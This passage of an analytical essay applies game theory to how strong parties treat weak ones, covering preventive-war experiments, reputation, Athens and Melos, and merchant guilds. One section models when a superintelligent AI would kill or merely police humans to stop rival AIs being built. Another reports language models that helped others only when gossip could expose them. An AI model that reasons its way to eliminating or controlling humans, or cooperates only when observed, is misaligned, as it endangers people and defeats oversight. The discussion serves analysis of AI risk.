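Let p₁ = 0.3, p₂ = 0.7, c_w = 0.2 and δ = 0.7. Fighting now is worth about 2.13 to the declining party (0.7/0.3 − 0.2). Suppose the rising party offers it the entire first prize, worth 1, to avoid war. From the second period on, the rising party will be the stronger side and will offer no more than the declining party could expect from fighting then. That is worth only 0.56 today, so accepting the offer gives the declining party 1.56 in total. It therefore attacks, although the war wastes resources and both sides could have done better with a lasting, fair division.

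The rising party would gladly promise such a division, but the promise isn't credible because the party will later be free to break it and will gain by doing so. Because of this commitment problem, war can follow even if nobody is mistaken or malicious. The rising party may not want to attack, and in this model it can't attack in the first period.

With these numbers the threshold for war is δ = 0.5. Tingley had 36 students play with a 30 percent chance of another period and 36 with a 70 percent chance. Once they had some experience, the first group rejected 51 percent of first offers and the second rejected 63 percent. The difference is in the predicted direction but could be chance (p = 0.08). It is clearer among offers of at least half the prize, where the first group rejected 45 percent and the second 61 percent. Theory predicts no rejections in the first group, so much of the fighting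 had some other cause.

In *Preventive Wars* (2022), Abbink, Dong and Huang used a simpler two-stage game and tried several ways of preventing the attack. In each stage, the rising player offers part of a 10-token prize, and the declining player accepts or fights. The winner of a fight takes the full 20 tokens from both stages, and fighting costs each player 5. The declining player wins 80 percent of fights in the first stage but only 30 percent in the second. Attacking at once is therefore worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens to the declining player, while the rising player can offer at most 10 before the balance shifts.

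| Version of the game | Value of attacking at once | Declining players who did so |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11 | 57% |
| Smaller shift in power | 9 | 41% |
| Rising player can bind itself to a second offer | 11 | 44% |
| Players can send messages first | 11 | 29% |
| Same two players for 20 games | 11 | 37% |
| Fighting costs 9 | 7 | 27% |
| Fighting costs 1 | 15 | 72% |

In the standard version, players gained nothing by announcing a generous second offer that didn't bind them, as the theory predicts. Binding offers helped less than they should have, partly because 42 percent of them were too small. Conversation, although it can't bind anyone, helped more than binding offers did.

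The result for players who met 20 times looks encouraging, but it depends on the loser of a fight coming back. The loser started the next game with a fresh endowment and could hold a grudge, which an eliminated party can't do. The result for conversation is more encouraging for a weak party, because talking requires no power. Still, more than a quarter of declining players who could talk attacked.

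According to Abbink and colleagues, the political scientist Robert Powell found the same combination, a large shift in power and no way to commit, in theories of civil war, coups and political transitions. In 2006 Powell added cases where the parties bargain over something that is itself a source of power, such as a fort on a hill. A party that gives up the fort to keep the peace will be weaker in the next negotiation. Being harmless today may therefore not protect a party with very little power, because the strong party also has to consider what the weak one's descendants might be able to do.

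### Whether the weak should arm

The weak party's obvious response is to arm itself. In the elimination model, this lowers the strong party's chance of winning, p, but raises the resources needed for guarding, a. If p falls from 0.9 to 0.8 while a rises from 1 to 2, the gain from attacking is 8 − 5 = 3, the same as before, so the weapons have not made the weak party any safer.

Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, finds a vicious circle of this kind between states. Paying for arms to deter an attack makes the existing peace less valuable to a state, and so makes war more tempting. States can agree to cut their arms, but only as far as a "war constraint", beyond which one of them would do better to attack. This happens even if both states are sure of each other's intentions.

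Real people are often unsure of each other, and fear can then lead them to do harm even when they have nothing to win. In an experiment reported in *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019), pairs of students in Australia earned money separately over 12 rounds, and each could buy one "rocket" a round for a dollar. A player with more rockets than the other could pay $1.50 to strike. The victim lost all past earnings and nine-tenths of future ones, and could never strike back. The attacker gained no money, so two selfish players, each sure the other was selfish, would neither arm nor strike.

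Among pairs who started with no rockets, 45 percent ended in a strike, compared with 70 percent when one player had a head start of half a rocket. A gap that couldn't close was therefore more dangerous than equal strength. But a wide gap may have been less dangerous than a narrow one. Seven of the nine unequal pairs that stayed at peace kept at least one and a half rockets apart, while 15 of the 21 strikes came when the players were only half a rocket apart.

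That pattern fits the idea that a party which poses no threat gives little reason to attack, but it is limited evidence. Every unequal pair started half a rocket apart, and nine strikes came in the first round, before the gap could widen. Players who let a wide gap open may also have been more trusting already. And since players never gained by striking, the experiment is evidence about attacks made from fear, not about attacks by a strong party that wants what the weak one has.

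### Humans as a threat to a superintelligence

Nate Soares thinks that humans who built one superintelligent AI could endanger it by building a second, which might be a real rival. Most people who expect a superintelligent AI to kill humans don't think we could beat it in a fight ourselves.

This is a commitment problem in which humans are the rising party. Suppose people sincerely promised never to build another superintelligence. A government or company could still try later, and might gain enormously if it succeeded. The first AI, which has a very long future to protect, couldn't rely on the promise.

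One reply is that policing humans would take little effort. Building a superintelligence takes advanced chips, which come from a small number of large factories, and enormous amounts of electricity. An AI that could kill eight billion people could presumably take over the factories and watch the power stations. If it could stop us from breaking our promises this way, it wouldn't need to trust us to keep them.

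The reply that sparing humans would take few resources is a good one, but what matters is whether it would take fewer than killing them. Suppose that sparing and policing humans would use a billionth of the AI's resources every year, and that an attack would certainly succeed. With a discount factor δ of 0.99, the AI would attack if doing so used less than a ten-millionth of one year's resources. That is a small amount for a superintelligence, but killing everyone might take even less. Nobody can estimate either number well, and both would probably fall as the AI grew more powerful. With amounts this small, even a faint concern for humans could determine whether the AI attacks.

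An AI might be able to do humanity great harm before it could reliably supervise every data center on Earth. During that period, policing them would take many resources or be impossible, and the AI would have the most reason to fear a rival. The argument that policing takes few resources therefore applies mainly to an AI that has already won.

It also describes a rather limited kind of survival. An AI that controlled every chip factory would have eliminated humans in the sense used here, since we could no longer affect what it did. It would then have no reason to kill us for its own safety, but we would have no way to deter it if it later found another use for the land we live on.

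### Many small deals instead of one decisive encounter

Humans also have reasons to strike first, before an AI becomes that powerful. If they think it will soon be too strong to control, they are a declining power in Fearon's sense, and switching it off would be a preventive attack.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that an AI whose goals differ from those people want it to have is, by default, in a prisoner's dilemma with humanity. Each side does best by destroying or permanently disabling the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

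A treaty wouldn't help, because nobody could enforce it. Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. They think a right not to suffer needless harm, like the one many countries give some animals, would do little for human safety. People gain nothing by honoring that right, so the AI would have little reason to expect them to keep doing so.

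Economic rights could replace one large gamble with many small ones. An AI might do a week's research for a company in return for computing time. If the company didn't provide the computing time, the AI would lose a week's work rather than its existence, and it could sue or deal with someone else. Each side would learn a little about the other at low risk. As trade grew, each would also have more to lose from a war, as the condition δL ≥ c requires.

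We can add this to the elimination model by assuming that peaceful trade gives the strong party a further 2 a period and that an attack would end it. In the original example, the gain from attacking then falls from 3 to 1 a period, and the threshold for δ rises from 0.75 to about 0.92. If trade is worth 3 or more a period, the strong party never gains by attacking, however patient it is.

The rocket experiment provides some direct support. In one version, Abbink and colleagues kept the half-rocket head start but let the players divide $7 between them in every round, if they could agree how. A strike ended these deals. The share of pairs with a strike fell from 70 percent to 27 percent, and players with the head start didn't use it to demand more, since nearly nine in ten deals were even splits. However, the $7 was more than the two players could earn separately, and neither could get it alone.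 It is generous to assume the same of trade between humans and a superintelligence.

The proposal is also weakest here. Trade prevents conflict only while each side has something to trade, and one side can lose that, as horses did when tractors replaced them. If human work stopped being valuable to AI systems, the payoff of 2 per period would shrink toward zero and the threshold would fall back to its original level.

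Contracts also depend on courts, and a court can make an AI pay damages only if somebody can enforce the judgment against it. Even with a right to sue, one side may still be able to make a decisive move in the larger game that contains these small deals. An AI faces the same risk from people, since a legislature that grants property rights can repeal them and confiscate the property.

Trade may even speed up the shift in power. An AI that can own property can save, and it might spend its savings on computing power, factories or political influence. If people expected this, they would again be in the position of Fearon's declining party, with a reason to act while they still could. Limits on what an AI may own could slow this shift, but they would also make peace less valuable to the AI. The proposal is therefore most promising while neither side could easily win and each still needs the other.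 The right to make contracts would not help a party that already has nothing to trade.

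## Reputation: what onlookers infer from how the strong treat the weak

The landowner also sells grain to merchants, borrows from lenders and collects rent from tenants, any of whom may hear what happened at the sluice. If they would treat the landowner differently afterward, the landowner may have a selfish reason to spare the villagers, even though the villagers can do nothing in return.

### What reputation has to be worth

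This argument for restraint works only if four things are true:

- Somebody outside the dispute learns how the strong party treated the weak one.
- The strong party needs something from that person.
- That person takes the treatment of the weak as a guide to how the strong party would treat them.
- Restraint makes that person readier to deal with the strong party, and not readier to defy it.

Suppose ten merchants each do business worth 4 coins a year to the landowner. If the village goes without water, each has a 50 percent chance of hearing about it, and a merchant who hears is 20 percentage points less likely to trade that year. The landowner can then expect to lose 10 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 4 = 4 coins a year. In general, with N onlookers,

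L = N × q × d × G

Here q is the chance that an onlooker learns of the act, G is what the onlooker's business is worth, and d is the amount by which harshness reduces the chance of getting that business. Restraint is worthwhile if δL ≥ c, the same condition as when the villagers could break fences. With δ at 0.9, δL is 3.6 coins, more than the 2 coins the water is worth, so the landowner opens the sluice.

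If any of these quantities is close to zero, so is L. Worse, d can be negative. Suppose ten tenants each pay 3 coins a year in rent and also have a 50 percent chance of hearing the news. A tenant who hears that the landowner gave up water to people with no claim on it becomes 20 percentage points more likely to withhold the rent. Restraint then loses the landowner an average of 3 coins a year.

| Who is watching | L | δL | Does the landowner open the sluice? |
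|---|---|---|---|
| Merchants | 4 | 3.6 | Yes |
| Merchants who are half as likely to hear | 2 | 1.8 | No |
| Merchants and tenants | 4 − 3 = 1 | 0.9 | No |
| Tenants only | −3 | −2.7 | No |

In the last row, the landowner would pay up to 2.7 coins a year to keep the water, even if it were worthless to the estate. The weak party can therefore be worse off with an audience than without one.

### Athens and Melos

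In 416 BC Athens sent 38 ships and more than 3,000 soldiers to the island of Melos, a Spartan colony that had tried to stay out of the war between Athens and Sparta. In *The Peloponnesian War*, Thucydides presents the talks before the siege as a dialogue, though he probably composed most of the words himself. The Athenians refuse to discuss justice, which they say matters only between equals in power, so the Melians have to argue that sparing them would be good for Athens.

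The Melians offer to be neutral and friendly. They warn that if Athens attacks them anyway, every other neutral city will conclude that its own turn is coming and will side with Athens's enemies. The Athenians reply that they are more worried about their own subjects, who assume that any city still independent must be too strong for Athens to conquer. These subjects would take friendship with a neutral Melos as a sign of Athenian weakness, and the Melians' hatred as a sign of Athenian power.

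Both the Athenians and the Melians assume that other Greeks will hear what happens and that their response matters to Athens, but they disagree about which Greeks matter. The Athenians say they worry little about the free cities on the mainland and that the danger comes from independent islanders and resentful subjects. The Melians consider only onlookers like the merchants in the table, while the Athenians consider only those like the tenants. Each side could be right about the onlookers it has in mind.

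Restraint can look like weakness because a strong party may hold back by choice or out of fear. Athens ruled by sea and Melos was an island, so leaving it alone could suggest that the Athenian fleet was unable to take it. The Athenians add that subduing the Melians is even more important because they are weaker than other islanders. Presumably it is more embarrassing to be defied by a small island than by a large one.

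The landowner's restraint would be harder to mistake for weakness, because guards stand at the sluice and nobody thinks the villagers could get past them. A helpless party that has never defied anyone may be less likely to be made an example of than one that can resist a little, as Melos could.

The Melians also hoped that Sparta would rescue them, because Sparta would lose its friends' trust if it abandoned its own colonists. The Athenians predicted that the Spartans would not risk crossing a sea that Athens controlled, and no rescue came. The Melians surrendered the following winter. The Athenians killed the men, sold the women and children into slavery and sent 500 settlers to take over the island. Sparta may have cared about its reputation, but a rescue would have meant giving aid at risk to itself.

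Later events don't settle who was right about the onlookers. Many of Athens's subjects did revolt, but only after it had lost an army and a fleet in Sicily in 413 BC. The historian Xenophon writes that when Sparta destroyed the last Athenian fleet in 405 BC, the Athenians lay awake fearing that they would suffer what they had done to the Melians. Sparta's allies wanted to destroy Athens, but Sparta refused, citing its service to Greece in the wars against Persia.

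### Hobbes and the Foole

Thomas Hobbes gave the best-known argument that selfish people should worry about their reputation. In "Of Other Laws of Nature", a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), a character called the Foole claims that it can be reasonable to break a covenant, or binding agreement, when doing so is to one's advantage, especially if the gain is so large that the winner can ignore other people's blame and even their power.

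Hobbes replies that where no government keeps the peace, nobody can survive without allies. Someone who openly says it is reasonable to cheat those who help him can join or stay in an alliance only if the other members make a mistake, and it would be foolish to rely on that to survive.

Hobbes's argument against cheating allies is a good one, but it assumes that everybody needs allies. The Foole's example is a man who gains a kingdom by treachery and then has little to fear from anyone. Hobbes answers that nobody can reasonably expect such an attempt to succeed, and that success would teach others to try the same. That might well deter an ambitious nobleman, but it has much less force against a ruler who is already secure.

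The argument is also about covenants, and the villagers have never had one with the landowner. In Hobbes's view, an action is unjust only if it breaks a covenant. The landowner's allies could therefore think that someone who takes water from strangers will still keep promises to friends, just as thieves who rob travelers may share the loot fairly. Hobbes's reply protects the weak only if the allies doubt that the landowner would keep those promises.

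Some onlookers have more reason than others to care how a powerful landowner treats villagers who have nothing to trade. A merchant who is paid on delivery and has plenty of other customers has little reason to care, because the merchant doesn't depend on the landowner. A lender is at the landowner's mercy until the loan is repaid, and an ally who agrees to disarm will be for much longer. Anyone who expects to be in the villagers' position, even briefly, has reason to find out how the landowner treats people who are already in it.

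A record of restraint could be valuable to a strong party that wants others to make themselves vulnerable to it. In Fearon's model, the rising party can't credibly promise to share the prize later, and a good record wouldn't help because each side already knows exactly what the other wants. But when others are unsure of a rising party's character, years of sparing people it could have robbed would be evidence that it might keep its promise.

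### Helping people who have helped others

Biologists have studied how reputation could sustain cooperation among people who never meet twice. In indirect reciprocity, you help me and somebody else later helps you because you did. *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) models this with an image score for every player, which rises by one when the player helps someone and falls by one when the player refuses.

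One simulation had 100 players. In each generation the computer drew 125 random pairs, so a player had only 2.5 encounters on average. Helping took 0.1 points from the donor and gave the recipient 1, and players with more points left more offspring. After 166 generations, every player's rule was to help anyone whose reputation score wasn't negative.

It is not hard to see what this depends on. Let b and c again be the benefit and the cost of help, and suppose that everybody else helps anyone they don't know to be selfish. A player who always helps gives once for each time they receive, and so nets b − c. A player who never helps pays nothing, but a potential donor knows their reputation with probability q and refuses. That player gets b(1 − q) on average. Helping is better if b − c > b(1 − q), which simplifies to

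q > c/b

If helping takes 1 unit of payoff from the donor and gives the recipient 3, cooperation requires each donor to have more than a one-third chance of knowing the recipient's reputation. Even then, cooperation may not last. When Nowak and Sigmund allowed occasional mutations, players who helped everyone gradually spread, because in a cooperative population they did no worse than choosy helpers. Selfish players then exploited them, until choosy helpers took over again.

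In this model, a party that gives help may later need it. If a strong party will never need help, b is zero and no value of q is high enough to sustain cooperation. Because the model concerns aid, it may also understate how much reputation a party would lose by robbing someone.

Weak parties that can't help anybody face a further problem. Under simple image scoring, a player who refuses to help a selfish person loses reputation, which seems unfair and discourages players from shunning cheats. Theorists have therefore proposed rules that excuse justified refusals. Sigmund (2015), in *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity*, counts 256 possible rules for judging a donor by the act and by whether donor and recipient were in good standing beforehand. According to Ohtsuki and Iwasa, only eight of these keep cooperation stable. Under all eight, a good player who refuses to help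 a bad one remains good.

The weak therefore depend on how the community regards them. If people regard the villagers as idlers who have never helped anyone, the landowner can refuse them water and stay in good standing under all eight rules. For the same reason, the colonists Hume described may have lost little standing among other colonists.

People seem to be less discriminating than the theory recommends, which is good for the weak. Milinski (2016), in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, reviews an experiment in which one member of each group was secretly told always to refuse to help. Players who refused to help this person had a good excuse, but the rest of the group still punished them almost as often as simple scoring predicts. Milinski suggests that people rarely know enough about the past to judge whether a refusal was justified, so they keep a rough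 count.

Incomplete knowledge can do more damage than this. Sigmund describes computer simulations of a stern rule, one of the eight, under which helping a bad person is bad. If players miss even a few of each other's actions, their opinions diverge until they might as well toss a coin to decide whether to help. A milder rule, which approves of helping anyone, holds up much better.

### When it pays to look harsh

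Economists' best-known model of reputation is about scaring off rivals. In *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978), Reinhard Selten imagined a chain with shops in 20 towns. In each town in turn, one potential rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival stays out, it earns 1 and the chain earns 5. If it enters, the chain can either share the market, in which case each earns 2, or start a price war, in which case each earns 0.

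A price war costs the chain 2, but each later rival it scares off is worth 3, so it seems sensible to fight the first few rivals. Backward induction leads to the opposite conclusion. The chain will share the market in the last town, because there are no later rivals to deter. Fighting in the second-to-last town therefore can't scare off the last rival, so the chain will share there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town.

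David Kreps and Robert Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts's *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, both published in 1982, avoid the paradox. They assume that rivals think there is a small chance that the chain is run by someone who always fights. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight too, since sharing even once would show rivals that it isn't run by such a person. With Selten's payoffs, Kreps and Wilson's model implies that a chance of one in a thousand is enough to keep the first eleven rivals out.

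Kreps, Wilson, Milgrom and Roberts used the same idea to explain why selfish players may cooperate for most of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. It also explains why a strong party might attack weak ones that it would otherwise leave alone. The chain loses business when customers distrust it, but benefits when rivals fear it enough to stay away. The Athenians saw the other islands as potential rivals, and attacking Melos could deter them just as fighting a competitor in the first town could deter the chain's later rivals.

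Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved a more general result in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (1989). One long-lived player faces a series of others, each of whom plays once and knows what happened before. If these others think there is any chance that the long-lived player is bound to act in a certain way, the long-lived player, if patient enough, can do almost as well as if it could bind itself to act that way.

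To see why, suppose merchants come to the estate one at a time. Each will deal only if fair treatment seems at least 50 percent likely, and they initially put the chance that the landowner is always fair at 1 percent. A merchant who refuses must have thought fair treatment less than 50 percent likely. If the landowner acts fairly anyway and the next merchant sees it, that estimate at least doubles. Six doublings would take it past 50 percent, so at most six merchants will refuse. A landowner who expects to trade for decades can easily tolerate six refusals.

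But a merchant who refuses to deal doesn't normally find out how the landowner would have treated them, so the landowner may never get the chance to build a reputation. The landowner's treatment of the villagers can still provide evidence of character, even though they have nothing to trade, because the landowner has to open or close the sluice every spring whether or not any merchant will deal. That evidence helps only if merchants think that someone who is fair to villagers will be fair to them.

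Fudenberg and Levine's theorem implies that a patient player can acquire whichever reputation is most profitable, whether or not it is one for restraint. The chain store profits most from a reputation for price wars.

A reputation also need not last. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (2004), Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson considered onlookers who see only unreliable signs of what a player did. For example, merchants who see the village's dry fields can't tell whether the landowner kept the water or there was a drought. Once they are almost certain that the landowner is fair, they will blame the weather for one bad harvest, so the landowner can keep the water now and then and lose hardly any trust. But this makes bad harvests downstream slightly more common than they would be under a truly fair landowner, and over enough years the merchants will notice.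 Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson proved that onlookers eventually learn the truth about the player, provided the reputation is for something the player would rather not do.

"Eventually" could be a very long time, and reputations last longer if onlookers keep getting new reasons to be unsure what the strong party is like, such as a change of owner. The result also applies to a false reputation for harshness. Still, a selfish strong party has a reason to use up the good reputation that a weak party relies on.

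### Help given without counting the cost

Onlookers can also learn from how someone reaches a decision. In *Cooperate without looking*, Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015) note that we like colleagues who agree at once to proofread a paper and are wary of those who first ask how many pages it has. They use an "envelope game" to explain why.

In each round, one player receives a sealed envelope showing how much they would gain by cheating, which is usually a little but occasionally a lot. The player may look inside before choosing to cooperate or cheat. The partner sees whether the player looked and which choice they made, then continues or ends the relationship.

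Suppose each round of cooperation is worth 1 to the tempted player, and a relationship that neither side ends has a 90 percent chance of another round, so lasting cooperation is worth 10. Cheating would bring 2 nine times in ten and 20 one time in ten. The partner gains 1 from each cooperative round but loses 15 if cheated, so someone who cooperates only when the temptation is small isn't worth dealing with (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 15 = −0.6).

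A player who looks and sees a temptation of 20 will cheat, because cooperating is worth only 10. A player who never looks faces an average temptation of 3.8 (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20), so cooperating is always better, provided the partner would leave on catching them looking. The partner can therefore trust a player who doesn't look and should leave one who does. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) gives a similar explanation using a simple model without repeated rounds.

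By this reasoning, the landowner will seem most reliable by opening the sluice without asking what the water would sell for elsewhere. This policy would be hard to adopt on purpose, because deciding that it is better not to calculate already takes calculation. Hoffman and colleagues think that people usually acquire such habits through learning or evolution, and feel them as principle, love or disgust. In a version of their model, people learn not to consider whether an encounter is one-shot, so others can count on them even when nobody could reward them. This may be another source of the generosity in dictator games.

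Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, confirmed an earlier finding that people who help without checking what it will cost them are more trustworthy, but found less clear evidence that onlookers trust them more. In the earlier work, people were also less likely to check the cost when others could see them deciding, so some of them were probably skipping the check to impress onlookers.

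### Why help to the powerless can be the best evidence

Nearly everyone is pleasant to rich customers, so such pleasantness is poor evidence of character. Suppose half of all landowners are kind and half are selfish, and that with nobody watching, 80 percent of the kind ones would spare a helpless village but only 10 percent of the selfish ones would. Someone who learns by accident that a landowner spared the village should then raise their estimate of the chance that the landowner is kind from 50 percent to 89 percent (0.8/0.9). If the landowners know that people are watching, and 70 percent of the selfish ones spare the village for the sake of appearances, the same act should raise the estimate only to 53 percent (0.8/1.5).

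Gambetta and Przepiorka (2014), in *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness*, tested this on 215 students at Oxford. Each first played a dictator game, choosing whether to keep £7 of £8 and give a powerless recipient £1, or keep £4.50 and give £3.50. Then they played a trust game with someone else. The truster could end the game at once, taking £3 and leaving the trustee £2, or send money to the trustee. The trustee then either kept £10 and left the truster £1, or kept £6 and returned £5.

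In some conditions, students chose their split before they knew a trust game would follow, and could later reveal it truthfully or hide it. Trusters found a generous split made this way more persuasive than one that might have been strategic or a lie. When students could lie about their earlier choice, the mean ones did, and then kept the money trusters sent them.

Onlookers are right to be suspicious of kindness to the powerless, because people who plan to exploit the next person they meet have the most to gain from seeming kind. The generous split costs a dictator £2.50. Being trusted is worth £8 to someone who plans to cheat, since it turns £2 into £10, but only £4 to someone who plans to be honest. Generosity therefore pays off for a cheat if it has more than a 31 percent chance of winning the truster over, while an honest person needs more than 63 percent.

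Restraint is the best evidence of good character when the strong party doesn't expect anyone to find out, but a selfish strong party has a reason for restraint only when it expects people to find out. This weakens the argument from reputation, because a clever enough audience would discount much of the restraint it saw in public, and the strong party would then have less reason to show it.

The difficulty is smaller if onlookers care more about conduct than about motives. A lender whose loan will be public knowledge may be content with a landowner who behaves well only in public. The difficulty is also smaller if the landowner can't easily tell which acts will come to light, because the safest way to have a good record is then to behave well every time. A strong party that can hide what it does can be more selective.

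### Audiences of students and fish

Experiments confirm that people reward a good reputation and that others know they do. The classic one is by Wedekind and Milinski (2000), which Milinski describes in his review. Eight groups of ten Swiss students played under false names. In each of six rounds, every student could give up 2 francs so that another received 4, and everyone could see the potential recipient's earlier decisions. The students knew that the recipient would never be able to repay them. In seven of the eight groups, students who were given money had been more generous on average than those who were refused.

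A later experiment is closer to the landowner's case because the beneficiaries were poor children far away who could never repay the help. Students in Germany played a similar game, and each could also give 2.50 marks to the children's charity UNICEF. When the group could see these gifts, players who had given to UNICEF received more from the others in the next round. Students gave much less when donations were private, so most of the giving depended on having onlookers.

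People also seem to keep track of when their reputation is at stake. In another experiment in the same review, each student had two false names, only one of which carried over into a game where a good reputation earned money. The students contributed much more to a common fund when they played under that name.

For some years, psychologists thought that even a picture of eyes could have this effect. Milinski cites studies in which people gave more when they saw two eye-like shapes on a computer screen, or paid more into a cafeteria's honesty box when it had a photograph of eyes on it. But Raihani and Bshary (2012, *A positive effect of flowers rather than eye images*) found that eyes made no significant difference in a large online dictator game, while people gave more after seeing pictures of flowers.

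Northover and colleagues (2017) combined the available experiments on pictures of eyes in *Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity*. One analysis, of about 2,700 people, found no evidence that the pictures make people give more. Another, of nearly 20,000, found no evidence that they make people more likely to give anything. This suggests that people aren't easily fooled into thinking they have an audience, so a weak party can't get much protection from symbols of being watched. It doesn't cast doubt on the effect of real audiences.

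Even fish cooperate more when potential clients are watching. The cleaner wrasse eats parasites off larger fish, but it prefers to eat their protective mucus. In *Image scoring and cooperation in a cleaner fish mutualism* (2006), Redouan Bshary and Alexandra Grutter found that client fish spent more time beside a cleaner they could see cooperating than beside one whose behavior they couldn't judge. Cleaners also learned to eat against their preference more often when their access to the next client depended on doing so.

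Bshary had already reported in *Biting cleaner fish use altruism to deceive image-scoring client reef fish* (2002) that some cleaners abuse this system. Cleaners that often bit their clients were especially good to the smallest ones, which offer the least food. This attracted larger fish, which the cleaners then bit. The small fish benefited, so attracting onlookers can protect a weak party. But if the larger fish had learned not to trust this display, the cleaners would have had no more reason to treat the small fish well.

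### Gossip among language models

Language models also cooperate more when others can find out what they did. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, researchers tested eight models in a donation game in which no pair met twice and each agent alternated between giving and receiving. They told the agents to maximize their own long-term payoff. In one condition, only the two agents involved knew what the donor had done. In the other, the recipient could broadcast a comment about it to everyone, in any of five tones from praise to harsh criticism.

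| Model | Helped without gossip | Helped with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

The researchers class the first four as reasoning models. These models never helped when nobody would hear about it, as the theory predicts for selfish players. When the agents knew which round would be the last, most of the reasoning models refused to help even with gossip. The effect of gossip is clear, but the exact percentages are uncertain because each agent made only about four decisions per game and the researchers ran five games per condition.

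The researchers also tried to break the system. They added an agent that always refused to help, and the others helped it less and less as word spread. When they added two agents that praised each other and slandered everyone else, most models checked the gossip against their own experience and still ended up ahead of the pair. Replacing the comments with a bare 1 or 0 sharply reduced cooperation unless the agents had agreed beforehand which number meant good.

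In this game, the news came from the recipients, whose only power over the donor was the ability to talk. Villagers who can tell passing merchants what happened at the sluice have that power too, and it might be worth more to them than broken fences. But a landowner could easily take it away by stopping the merchants from visiting the village, or by driving the villagers out before they could tell anyone.

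The experiment also gave every donor a strong reason to care about gossip, because every donor would soon be a recipient. It included no agent powerful enough never to need help or too weak ever to give it. The models that refused to help whenever nobody would hear about it gave little reason to expect that they would spare a weak party once they needed nothing from the agents who might hear.

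## Rules enforced by third parties on behalf of those who cannot pay

Two merchants hear that the landowner has kept the water from the village, and both stop buying the estate's grain. One thinks the landowner is probably a cheat. The other believes the landowner is honest with customers, but stops buying to avoid being expelled from a merchants' association that forbids its members to deal with anyone who starves a village.

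The merchant who suspects a cheat is responding to the landowner's reputation, while the association's member is taking part in third-party enforcement. This means that people who have not been wronged punish or refuse to deal with a wrongdoer because a rule requires it. In the earlier example, the landowner's damaged reputation with ten merchants meant an expected loss of 4 coins a year. If every merchant who hears the news obeys the association's rule, the expected loss rises to 10 × 0.5 × 4 = 20 coins a year. The merchants also no longer have to work out whether a landowner who spares the village is kind or only pretending to be.

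It is less obvious why merchants would obey, since a merchant who makes 3 coins a year from the estate's grain has to give up that income for villagers who can never return the favor.

### How a community holds its members to a rule

Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, proved a folk theorem for communities. A community can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and the labels change in a systematic way. (Indirect reciprocity uses labels too, but they record who has helped, which is awkward for people who never can.)

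The merchants' association can use membership as its label. A member loses it by buying from the landowner or by continuing to deal with an expelled merchant. If the merchant makes 3 coins a year from the landowner and 10 from other members, breaking the rule isn't worth it. The other members have the same reason to shun a merchant who breaks it. None of them has to care about the villagers, as long as each expects the rest to keep the rule.

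Communities without labels, where people know only what has happened to them, can enforce cooperation by a cruder method. Anyone who gets cheated starts cheating everybody else, their victims do the same, and the damage eventually comes back to whoever began it. This doesn't help the villagers, who deal only with the landowner and so can't pass the damage on.

Kandori's theorem covers only mutually beneficial outcomes, so it applies only if the landowner also gains from belonging to the community. A landowner who sells 40 coins' worth of grain a year will give up 2 coins' worth of water to keep selling it, but one who sells nothing has no such reason. The theorem also allows rules that harm the weak. A community could expel anyone who gives water to outcasts, and kind people would then refuse them water for fear of being expelled.

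### Merchants against rulers

Medieval rulers promised to protect foreign merchants, who paid them tolls. Once the merchants had arrived, a ruler could save money by leaving them unprotected, or take their goods. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994), in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, argue that merchant guilds emerged because they made rulers' promises of safety believable.

Repeated dealings were not enough to protect a merchant from a ruler, even though a merchant who had been robbed could refuse to come back. Greif's later book chapter, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, explains that when a city has about as much trade as it can use, losing one merchant hardly matters, because others take over the business.

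Suppose 1,000 merchants bring a city trade worth 1,000,000 coins a year, and trade falls by k² coins if k of them stay away. The city collects a toll of 10 percent and spends half of it on protection. By leaving one merchant unprotected for a year it saves 50 coins. With δ at 0.9, it loses this much later on:

| Merchants who never return | Yearly fall in trade | City's loss in today's coins |
|---|---|---|
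| 1 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 100 | 45 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 450,000 |

The city will cheat the merchant if only he leaves in response, or if he and nine friends leave, but not if everyone leaves. The chapter proves more generally that, at the most profitable volume of trade, a boycott by the victims alone won't deter even the most patient ruler, and that spreading the news to a few others for each victim doesn't help.

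A joint embargo is hard to keep up, because a merchant who breaks it faces few rivals and the ruler has good reason to treat that merchant well. The guilds therefore disciplined their own members. Many guilds controlled trade in their home towns, so they could punish an embargo-breaker by taking away a profitable business there. In 1343, while Genoa was boycotting the Persian city of Tabriz, a Genoese merchant named Tommaso Gentile fell ill in the Pamir mountains and took the shortest way home, through Tabriz. His father had to explain this to Genoa's board of overseas trade, which accepted the excuse because Gentile had been carrying no goods.

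German merchants came from many small towns and took longer to organize. In 1280 they joined other foreigners in leaving Bruges, which soon offered them new terms. After the merchants returned, the city ignored its agreement with the Germans but respected the rights of the better organized Italians and Spaniards.

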